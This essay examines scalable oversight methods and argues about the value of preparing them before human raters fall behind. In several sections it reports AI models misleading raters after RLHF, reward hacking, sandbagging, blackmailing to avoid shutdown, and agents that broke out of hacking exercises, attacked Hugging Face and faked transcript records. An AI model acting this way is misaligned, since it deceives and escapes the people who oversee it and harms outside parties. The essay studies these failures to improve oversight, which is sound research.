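# Preparing scalable oversight methods before human raters can no longer judge AI outputs: what the preparation is worth

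## Human ratings, oversight protocols and the insurance argument

Scalable oversight is a research area in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. It looks for ways people can still judge AI work accurately as AI becomes more capable than they are, usually with help from AI. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. It adds that the problem is hard to study because no system at the time was broadly better than people.

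Researchers have been proposing such methods since 2018. As far as outsiders can tell, some of them are not yet part of any developer's training process, though companies don't publish everything. People who fund or do the work often defend it by comparing it to insurance. They say the methods may do little for a developer today, but there may be no time to invent them once people can no longer judge what the models produce.

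### How human ratings train a model

A newly built language model has learned from a very large body of writing to predict which word tends to come next, which is a different skill from doing what a user asks. Developers close much of this gap with human raters, who score or compare the model's outputs, and use their judgements to train or test the model. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model learns by trial and reward, and the rewards come from people's judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used on its model GPT-3.

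OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. They first wrote examples of good answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. They then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. Using rankings on about 33,000 prompts, the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer, so that it could score any answer. Finally, the language model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This last step used no human labels. Raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many.

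The reward model is in effect a copy of the raters' judgement, including their mistakes, that the developer can consult as often as it likes. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the language model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to "human values" in any wider sense.

Optimisation makes the mistakes worse, because it rewards whatever the reward model overrates. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from Atari video games. When researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it, the score from the reward model kept rising while the agent's actual game score plummeted. When the error is in the human ratings themselves, there is no game score to reveal it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues,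 2022) warns that if a rater doesn't check carefully, the model may learn to give answers that look good but are systematically flawed, in ways that exploit the rater's biases. Raters already miss errors in practice. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) ran an AI critic over ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless" and confirmed hundreds of errors in it.

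The recipe works as well as it does mostly because judging is easier than doing. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, people can evaluate results they couldn't have produced. This assumption holds for a wide range of tasks, but not for all of them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imagine a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No rater could reliably say whether the code does what the user wanted or whether it is safe to run. In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike said that AI keeps improving, but the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate doesn't rise with it. In *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) pictures two lines that cross at the point where human supervision can no longer cope with what the models generate.

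### The main oversight protocols

An oversight protocol is a specified procedure for judging AI work with AI help. Proposed protocols differ mainly in which tasks the AI does and which the person does.

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge decides who won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, illustrate it with a choice of holiday. One debater recommends Alaska, the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge can follow this one line of argument to a point small enough to settle, without comparing every possible destination. In an idealised version with perfect debaters, a judge with modest computing power could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is far larger than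 the class of problems whose answers such a judge could check alone. Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they treat as an empirical question. Experimenters are still testing that claim. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports gains for human judges and mixed results for AI ones.

Amplification means answering or judging a hard question by splitting it into easier ones that people and AI assistants can handle. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) set out the original scheme, in which a person breaks up the question, several copies of the current AI answer the pieces, and the person combines the answers. The AI then learns to produce the combined answer in one go, which makes it a better assistant for the next round. The experiments used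 toy problems in which a hand-coded algorithm stood in for the person, so they did not test whether people can split up real questions this way.

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, applies the same idea to rating. Suppose a developer wants to train an AI to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take raters far too long, so the developer first trains assistants on simpler jobs, such as summarising the plot or tracking how a character develops, and the raters score the novel with the assistants' help. Each generation of assistants helps people rate the next. The proposal left open whether small errors in one generation would grow into larger ones in the next.

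AI-written critiques are simpler. A model reads another model's answer and points out flaws, and the rater checks whether each flaw is real. Saunders and colleagues observe that confirming a bug in code is easier than finding it. But the critic model can also invent flaws, and McAleese and colleagues note that invented bugs could lead raters into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

Weak-to-strong supervision leaves the supervisor as weak as before and bets on the student. Burns and colleagues trained a stronger model on labels from a weaker one, to see how far it would exceed its teacher. The hope is that the strong model already has most of the relevant knowledge, so that even poor labels are enough to draw it out. They measure success as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

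PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model gets 80% after training on correct labels. If the strong model gets 75% after training on the supervisor's flawed labels instead, the PGR is (75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), or 0.75. A PGR of 0 would mean that the strong model did no better than its supervisor.

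### The charge of wasted effort, and the reply

A training method has no effect on models until somebody trains one with it. An obvious complaint about protocols that no developer has adopted is therefore that years of work produced papers but haven't changed the models people use.

*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* ("p doom" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe) makes a harsher version of the complaint. It argues that without regulation safety research is optional, so cautious companies adopt it and slow down while reckless ones skip it and pull ahead. On that view, a method could do more harm if some companies adopt it than if none do. A commenter on *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment* says the main companies now share so little, and give outsiders so little access to their largest models, that outside work has trouble influencing them.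 A commenter on *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* objects that profit-seeking developers will make superhuman supervision a top priority as soon as it becomes tractable. If so, the early work would be redundant, and funding it would be largely a waste.

The insurance reply is that all this looks at the wrong date. Nobody calls a fire policy wasted because the house is still standing. Spelled out, the reply needs five premises:

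1. The methods add little while human raters cope.
2. Raters will fall behind on work that matters.
3. The lead time of a method, from starting work on it to having it tested and running in a developer's training process, is longer than the warning time, from clear signs that raters are failing to the point where the failure does serious harm.
4. A method that researchers build on weaker models will still work on stronger ones.
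5. Developers will use it.

The insurance argument starts from the premise that no oversight protocol yet improves training. This is an odd premise for a defence, because accepting it means conceding the critics' main point. If a protocol does already improve training, developers should adopt it for that benefit, and nobody needs the insurance argument to justify it. A developer could test this by training with and without the protocol on tasks where human ratings still work, and comparing the results.

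Experimenters can also measure whether raters will fall behind by giving them tasks whose answers are known by other means and tracking how their accuracy changes as the tasks get harder. The harm from falling behind depends on the task. It is small if raters can no longer rank poems, but may be significant if they can no longer tell whether code is safe to run.

Debate is one data point on how long an oversight method takes to develop. Irving and colleagues proposed it in May 2018, and in October 2026 researchers were still running experiments to find out which judges it helps. Those eight years reflect how few people worked on the idea as much as how long the work had to take. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) think it plausible that AI will automate AI research and so speed up its own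 progress, which would leave very little calendar time to notice problems and react. The reply holds only if developing a method takes longer than the time between the warning and the need for it.

The premise about stronger models is the hardest to test because those models don't exist yet. Researchers have to let a weaker person or model stand in for the future overseer and see what happens as the capability gap widens. Burns and colleagues admit that the analogy is imperfect, since a small model's errors may differ in kind from people's, and human errors may be especially easy for future models to imitate. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", which means that general capabilities won't make large sudden jumps for a given increase in computing power and research effort. Their methods then only have to hold for the next few steps up in scale, with a chance to test at each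 step. If capabilities do jump, this premise probably becomes hard to defend. *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight"* raises a separate concern about circularity. If people trust a model because a trustworthy assistant helped to judge it, somebody still has to establish that the assistant was trustworthy.

Whether developers adopt a method depends heavily on what they must give up to use it. Leike and colleagues wanted safe training to carry no penalty in cost or performance, so that no developer would have a reason to avoid it. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats a developer as having a safety budget, which is the amount of usefulness it is willing to give up. The evidence to look for is what developers did with earlier methods once those were ready, and how much they had to give up to use them.

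### Alignment "on easy mode"

*Alignment is not solved* (Jan Leike, 2026) gives the clearest recent statement of the first two premises. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend.) Leike works on alignment at Anthropic and co-wrote the papers on recursive reward modelling, AI-written critiques and weak-to-strong supervision, and so has good reason to think well of these methods. In January 2026 Leike wrote that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", because the models weren't really superhuman yet and people could read and understand their outputs. Being able to read the outputs helps with nearly all of the work, including making training data, reviewing records of what a model did, and telling whether a change has helped.

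Leike says Anthropic used fairly simple measures of this kind to reduce agentic misalignment to essentially zero in its models from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward. Agentic misalignment is when a model acts against its developer or users, for instance by blackmailing people who plan to shut it down. Leike does not credit debate or amplification with the result, which is roughly what we would expect if the reply's opening premise is right.

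Leike expects the ease to end once people no longer understand what models are doing on many tasks. Much of the current approach won't work the same way then, and developers will be trying to improve a score on a test that they can't inspect and don't fully trust. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, had made the same distinction two months earlier in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He wrote that the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers had not really arrived. AI help was useful for reading some records, but only because they had become so long.

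Both statements are about the models available when they were written, and the claim that raters will fall behind is a forecast. Other evidence suggests that it was already too simple to say that raters could cope. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested fact-checking because raters already found it hard, and found that combining human and AI ratings was more accurate than using either alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that AI often outperforms unaided human oversight. People were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items across its tasks.

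These findings conflict with Leike and Hubinger less than they seem to. An alignment researcher who can spend an afternoon on one worrying transcript is in a very different position from a contractor with a queue of answers to check. Buck Shlegeris (2024) argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that the central difficulty is the cost of each judgement. The line between ordinary rating and scalable oversight has also blurred. In Leike's preferred measure of alignment, an AI auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour and a separate AI judge grades the outcome. Claude was already doing most of the transcript reading, so even easy mode involved a good deal of AI help.

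Leike also reports that for much of 2025 Anthropic aimed its scalable oversight research at hard fuzzy tasks, which have no clear check of success and on which human judgement is unreliable. It made little progress. The team's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which it had labels don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques had nothing to improve. This matters for the insurance reply because a funder can't tell from the lack of a gain today whether the methods add little only for now or will never add much on tasks of this kind.

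Leike isn't especially alarmed, because he thinks developers need only build an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, and this AI can then work out the rest. The plan would weaken the premise about timing, because a human head start of several years would be worth much less if such an AI could invent and test an oversight protocol in a few weeks. Hubinger likes the plan but still thinks people need to work on the hard problems now, partly because a race between companies might not leave the AI enough time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that the AI's work may include arguments that people can't evaluate.

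### Why the reply describes an option

"Option" describes this preparation slightly better than the usual word, "insurance". Insurance pays out after a loss, whereas an option gives its holder the right to do something later on terms secured now. An option is worth nothing to a holder who never manages to use it.

A farmer worried about drought could buy crop insurance, which would pay out after the harvest failed. The farmer would only have to file a claim. Alternatively, the farmer could pay a neighbour for the right to draw on a well next summer. That might save the crop, which insurance can't do, but only if the farmer notices the drought while the plants are still alive, the well has water in it, and there is a pump.

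A tested oversight protocol is like the well. It lets a developer change how it judges and trains its models before a badly supervised model does damage, but it compensates nobody afterwards. The value of having that ability in advance is the method's option value. Shah and colleagues come close to saying this about their own plans. They accept that preparation for severe harms has to start before there is clear evidence of the capabilities behind them. Because powerful AI might arrive soon, they want an "anytime" approach, with mitigations that a developer could put in place quickly if needed.

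A funder buying insurance mainly needs to ask how likely the loss is and whether the insurer will pay. If preparation is instead an option, the funder should also ask who will notice when the methods are needed, and whether those people will still be able to use them. They may not be, because code can stop running on new systems and the people who understood it can take other jobs. The option's value also depends on the alternatives, which is why it matters so much whether AI researchers could invent the methods later. If raters never fall behind, the funder can leave the methods unused, and the loss is roughly the money spent on the research plus whatever else the same people would have done.

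The decision to pay for the research depends on all five premises, but in different ways. If the methods already help, the case for the research gets stronger and no longer needs the insurance argument. If any of the other four premises is false, the option loses most of its value. Someone who gives each of those four a 70% chance, and treats them as independent, should therefore put the chance that all four hold at about 24%. For the same reason, the best use of the next grant may be something other than work on the protocol. Another good experiment adds little to a method that already does well in experiments if no developer has anyone who could use the method.

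## Finding out where human raters have already fallen behind

To test raters on tasks with known answers, a developer shows them a mix of right and wrong outputs without saying which is which. The developer records how often they approve a wrong output (the false approval rate) and how often they reject a right one (the false rejection rate). Both rates are needed because a rater who approves everything has a false rejection rate of zero but catches no errors.

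How useful ratings are for training depends on how much more often raters approve right outputs than wrong ones. If they approve 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, the gap is 70 points, and training on their ratings mostly pushes the model towards being right. If the gap shrinks to zero, the model learns only whatever else raters like. The developer should repeat the test with outputs from stronger models, and again with experts who have more time. If the gap disappears for contractors with ten minutes but stays wide for experts with an afternoon, the developer can fix the problem by paying for experts' time. More money won't fix it if the gap disappears for the experts too.

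*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports a small test of this kind. Twelve people with teaching experience scored teaching videos, then saw an AI's scores for the same videos. The researchers had secretly replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points off on a five-point scale. They warned the raters that the AI could be wrong, and they used only errors that a viewer could confirm from the video. The raters still caught only 44% of the planted errors (a false approval rate of 56%) and objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores (the false rejection rate), a gap of 34 points. These figures are rough because there were only 26 planted errors.

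The table applies those two rates to 1,000 outputs from models of different quality.

| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Wrong ones approved | Right ones rejected | Raters' total mistakes | Mistakes if they approved everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 280 | 50 | 330 | 500 |
| 200 | 112 | 80 | 192 | 200 |
| 50 | 28 | 95 | 123 | 50 |

The raters are equally skilled in every row, but once fewer than about 19% of the outputs are wrong, they make more mistakes than they would by approving everything. Their ratings may still be useful, since a missed error can do far more harm than a needless rejection. But a developer can't judge its raters by their overall accuracy, because that depends heavily on how good the model is.

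When a task has no answer key, a developer can ask experts to recheck a sample of what the first reviewers approved. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes such a check on an AI reviewer, though the method works just as well for human reviewers. The AI had accepted 14,274 medical claims, and a blind expert review of 100 of them found five errors. After weighting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of the accepted claims were wrong, or about 450, with a plausible range from 0.7% to 6.7%. Claims that a second AI judge disputed were wrong 27.3% of the time, against 2.2% for claims drawn at random, so disagreement between judges is a good guide to where experts should look.

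Rechecking finds only the errors that experts can detect. *One note in three* (2026) cites a vendor's study in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI-written medical notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. The vendor has an obvious interest in the higher number. But if that number is even roughly right, experts could recheck AI outputs and wrongly conclude that all is well.

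### When training exploits the raters

Error rates on a fixed set of outputs can understate the problem, because training changes the outputs. In the classic demonstration, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used ordinary RLHF to train 7-billion-parameter models, far weaker than today's, to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions per task. The 35 readers had three minutes per answer. The ten student programmers had ten minutes per program, could run their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. The answer key for the questions about passages came from readers with no time limit, and each program was checked with an average of 34 automatic tests.

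Training raised the raters' approval by 6 to 9 points on the reading task and by 14 points on programming, but correctness barely changed. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that raters approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. On programming questions of the same kind, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so reduced effort doesn't explain the rise in programming.

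The trained models had become better at giving answers that looked right. They made up more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their programs became harder to read, so raters relied on a few simple tests, which the programs passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, though it typically failed the rater's first test.

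Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models did improve at the task, and they misled raters far less often when they were wrong, which makes it fairly clear that the flawed reward caused the problem. Any developer can run the same check by tracking approval and correctness separately during training, on tasks with known answers. If approval rises and correctness doesn't, the developer's raters have fallen behind that model.

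I would not apply the 2024 percentages to current models, which are much more capable and which developers train differently. Even before training began, the raters approved 30% to 47% of the wrong outputs. They might have done much better with an hour per answer.

### The cost of each judgement

Shlegeris argues that people could often judge an AI's action if they spent long enough on it, but an AI takes so many actions that a developer can spend only a tiny fraction of the project's budget on judging each one. In practice, raters fall behind when judging an action properly takes longer than the developer will pay for. Some actions may be too subtle to judge on any budget, but Shlegeris expects failures caused by limited budgets to matter more with the first very powerful models, which may not be much smarter than people.

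AI agents can act too often for humans to review everything they do, even when a competent engineer could judge each action. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking exercises when hundreds of them broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. If a reviewer needs three minutes per action, reviewing them all takes 880 hours, or 22 working weeks for one person. Keeping up during the attack would take about 15 reviewers on duty day and night. If each action takes half an hour, because the reviewer has to read what came before it, the total becomes 8,800 hours and nearly 150 people on duty.

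Speed matters as well as volume, because reviewers who reach the right verdict a week late can only explain the damage. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were behind the hack.

How much checking is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm an error does. In an experiment on reviewers of AI drafts, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) counts each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours lost. Nine lookups cover a whole draft, so a full check takes 27 minutes and saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts (27 ÷ 600 minutes) contain an error. As models improve, their error rate can fall below that threshold, and a sensible reviewer then stops checking everything. If a missed error loses 1,000 hours instead, a full check saves time at any error rate above 0.045%. A good model's work can therefore go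 unchecked, which is fine for quarterly sales figures but not for code that controls who has access to a server.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack ran into the same limit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. Hall and Thompson say in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026) that the transcripts were often millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at an ordinary pace. At one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than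 30 years to read full-time.

So the investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 of credits from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, far more than the team could check. One of them left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two datasets. The team missed these errors for some time and expects there are others. The model doing the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the attack, and the team couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

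METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, which fits Shlegeris's argument well. But the investigators also estimate that over 7% of the transcripts contained records the agents had faked. These fakes were all small and easy to spot, but the investigators note that sufficiently good tampering might leave no trace in a transcript, in which case even a reviewer with unlimited time would be reading a false record.

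AI help can greatly reduce the human time needed per judgement, even when it isn't reliable enough to make the final decision. Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on transcripts that people had already labelled. At a setting where the auditors wrongly flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, the best ones caught nearly all cases of reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) and around 80% of sandbagging (hiding an ability). Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts involve sandbagging. The auditor would flag 80 of those and 495 innocent ones. At half an hour each, people could review these 575 in about 290 hours, instead of 5,000 hours for the full set. The auditor would miss 20 cases, which is tolerable for estimating how common sandbagging is, but not if a single case could be a disaster.

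### Where a machine can replace the rater

A machine can check some work without any human judging the reasoning. The clearest case is formal proof, in which the author writes every step in a language such as Lean and a small program confirms that each step follows. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. Torres (2026) recounts in *No. 035* that it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. No rater could have judged the proof by reading it, but the Lean community was able to certify it the next day without anyone doing so. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the community's announcement of "full confidence" in the proof.

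People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. That was easy here because Lean's shared library already contained a statement of the hypothesis, but it is harder when an AI writes both the statement and the proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit that found hundreds of defects in Lean benchmarks, including statements that were true only because their conditions could never be met. Even a flawless proof of such a statement is worthless. Raters therefore have to check the definitions and the claim carefully, though this is much less work than checking the whole proof.

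Formal checking also takes much less effort than it used to. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote a complete 13-million-line, computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. I expect formal checking to replace human raters in more of mathematics, and for any software whose requirements somebody can state exactly. Ordinary software tests are a much weaker substitute because they cover only the inputs their author thought of, and the programs in the 2024 experiment exploited that. Formal checking can't yet be used to evaluate advice, because nobody knows how to state formally what makes advice good.

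### Where the need has arrived

Raters fall behind at different times on different kinds of work, and on some kinds they already have.

Human raters have already fallen behind in mathematics without formal proof. Experts can still judge such work, but slowly. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an internal model had produced from about 4,000 problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that about half were unverified at release, and that within days the company had withdrawn three and revised fourteen. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used 16 AI proofs of research problems, each refereed by two or three mathematicians, and 13 were flawed.

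Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give a formula for what this costs when an AI filter screens proofs before experts see them:

expert reviews per valid proof = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − T) ÷ (p(1 − F))

Here p is the share of proofs that are valid, T is the share of invalid proofs that the filter rejects, and F is the share of valid proofs that it rejects by mistake. If one proof in 100 is valid and there is no filter, experts read 100 proofs for each valid one. On research problems, the team's filter OSVerify had a T of about 58% and an F of about 5%, using a deliberately weak model. At those rates, experts would read about 45 proofs for each valid one, which would still take a lot of a mathematician's time.

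The team also ran OSVerify on eleven OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in every one, all of which OpenAI's own models had missed. Liu, who helped to build the tool, says that experts confirmed the mistakes and that the main conclusions survived. In another case, OSVerify found an error that leading models had missed in twelve rounds of checking. The builders of a tool are likely to pick cases that flatter it. Even so, experts could recognise these errors once somebody pointed them out, and AI-written critiques depend on that ability.

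Human reviewers have already fallen behind on the volume of AI-written code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) studied proposed code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Most of the AI-written changes got no review, and AI agents did most of the reviews that took place. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) examined 675 security-related changes, drawn from more than 33,000 by AI agents, and found that project owners had accepted many flawed ones. The weaknesses were familiar types that a competent reviewer would know. These results show that people often don't judge AI code, but not that they can't, and a way to review it that takes less effort would be useful now. Code that experts can't follow even with plenty of time probably isn't far off, but these studies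 don't measure it.

In medicine, human raters have already fallen behind on paperwork, but it is less clear whether they have on diagnosis. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Physicians seem to do better with blatant fabrications. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, the one fabrication in 50 AI drafts was a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

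Two studies of diagnosis measured the harm from AI advice in different ways, so their results conflict less than they seem to. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. In the lung pathology trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), experts lost accuracy after seeing the AI's advice in only 0.6% of observations. The pathology figure counts all observations, including those where the AI was right, while the mammogram figures cover only wrong suggestions. A hospital could therefore see little harm overall from a good model and still have specialists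 who rarely catch its mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify.

Heavy use of AI may also weaken reviewers' skills, since a doctor who mostly approves drafts gets less practice working without them. The mammogram experiment didn't test this, because it only measured how readers responded to wrong advice. A hospital or developer could test it by having the same reviewers judge a set of known cases without AI, before they start using it and every few months afterwards, and comparing their scores with those of colleagues who don't use it. If the reviewers' scores drop, raters can fall behind even if the models don't improve. The loss of skill would also hurt most oversight protocols, which still need a person at the end who can tell a real flaw from an invented one.

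Human raters are close to falling behind in scientific review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists compared AI and human reviews of published papers and judged GPT-5.2's review to match or beat the best human one on 48.6% of the papers. AI reviewers raised significant problems more often than the best human reviewer, but they were also wrong more often. Human reviewers are evidently missing things, but it still takes an expert to sort the AI's good points from its bad ones.

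**Human raters are still far from falling behind on everyday requests.** People know what they asked for and whether they got it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) took real conversations in which a user had complained, and compared a revision that fixed the complaint with one that didn't. An AI judge preferred the fixed version in only 34% to 54% of cases. I wouldn't rely on the exact figures, because another AI decided which version counted as fixed, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with people's. But the user is probably still the better judge of a recipe or a cover letter.

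Hard fuzzy tasks, such as choosing a research strategy, can't be placed on this scale because there is no answer key to measure raters against. Raters may already have fallen behind on these tasks without anyone being able to show it. A funder who waits for measured failure before paying for preparation could therefore wait too long on the tasks where preparation matters most.

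## Comparing the time a method takes to build with the warning there will be

Preparing an oversight protocol in advance matters only if a developer wouldn't have time to build one after its raters began to fail, which means when

lead time > warning time + delay

Lead time includes the time needed to integrate the method into the developer's training process. The delay is any extra time companies or governments can gain by slowing AI development. Suppose a protocol takes five years to build and integrate, the warning comes two years before the harm, and governments can arrange a one-year slowdown. The developer then has three years from the warning, so somebody must have started work at least two years before it for the protocol to be ready in time.

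Early work also has to finish in time. If serious harm is ten years away and the warning will come only in the final year, a protocol that takes five years to build is well worth starting today. If the harm is two years away, the same protocol will probably be finished too late. Preparation is worth most when the harm is far off but the warning will be short.

### How long debate has taken

Debate is the best case for measuring lead time because it has a long public record. When Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, they left almost all the experiments to later work and noted that the dialogue models of the time were far below human performance.

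People could debate straight away, though. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes experiments in which human debaters argued about physics problems in front of a human judge. When dishonest debaters dodged questions, the researchers imposed a stricter format. When dishonest debaters used ambiguous wording to evade challenges, the researchers added cross-examination. This quick cycle of finding and fixing flaws stopped in 2020 at obfuscated arguments, for which Barnes and Christiano wrote that they had no fix. These are long arguments with a flaw that neither the judge nor the honest debater can locate.

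Progress on the theory was much slower after that. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, November 2023) set out versions of debate that an honest debater could win with a realistic amount of computation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, June 2025) proposed a way round obfuscated arguments. Three of its co-authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an early version, and the corrected text is from July 2026. Irving, another co-author, said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in about June 2026 that there was still no good solution.

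Other researchers were meanwhile testing debate in training. One group trained debaters by self-play in 2024, but most of this work came in 2026. In May, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate helps a weaker AI judge label a stronger model's answers. In August, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate at Google DeepMind to train a capable model on maths problems. In October, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* still listed debaters' exploitation of the judge as an open challenge.

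More than eight years passed between the proposal and Google DeepMind's training test, and integration is still to come. Researchers spent some of those years waiting for models that could debate. But that wait doesn't explain the five years between the discovery of obfuscated arguments and the proposed way round them, because that work was theoretical and didn't need better models. The small number of researchers is a likelier reason, since Resolution, a research organisation that Irving co-founded in 2026, says there are no large alignment organisations focused on theory.

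### Why AI-written critiques were faster

AI-written critiques took about two years to go from published research to the start of integration into a company's rating process. Saunders and colleagues published their work on them in 2022. In June 2024, OpenAI announced in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* that it was beginning to build similar critics into its process.

This was faster mainly because critiques fit into OpenAI's existing process. As McAleese and colleagues describe, contractors planted subtle bugs in code ChatGPT had written and then ranked critiques of it, much as raters already ranked ordinary answers. The critic was the same general type of model as ChatGPT, and a person still gave the final rating. The researchers also worked for the company that ran the training process, so they had nobody else to persuade and probably finished sooner than outsiders would have.

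Debate changes the training itself, because one model has to learn two opposing roles at once. In Google DeepMind's early runs, the critic's output grew longer until it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. The team had to limit critiques to 150 words, and it quartered the learning rate (how much the model changes at each step) to keep training stable. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to fool the judge unless developers add restrictions like these. Each developer will have to repeat some of this tuning on its own models.

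Two methods are a very small sample, but they suggest a lead time of two or three years for a method that fits into existing training, and most of a decade for one that changes that training and runs into a serious theoretical problem. Developers may be able to get part of debate's benefit sooner, since Elasky and colleagues got most of it from a single critique with no rebuttals.

### How soon the methods might be needed

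The rough deadline for building a scalable oversight method is the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at almost everything. By then, people will need help to judge most of what AI does.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that the most likely date was two to three years away. He thinks the main uncertainty is whether AI will become good at fuzzy tasks as well as at tasks with clear answers. He expects progress on fuzzy tasks to lag by less than a few years, because companies keep buying and generating training data for more kinds of work.

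In a November 2026 interview, Paul Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow down (Patel, 2026). If the chance stayed at one in three every year, which Christiano doesn't claim, there would be a 30% chance of no superintelligence after three years and a 2% chance after ten.

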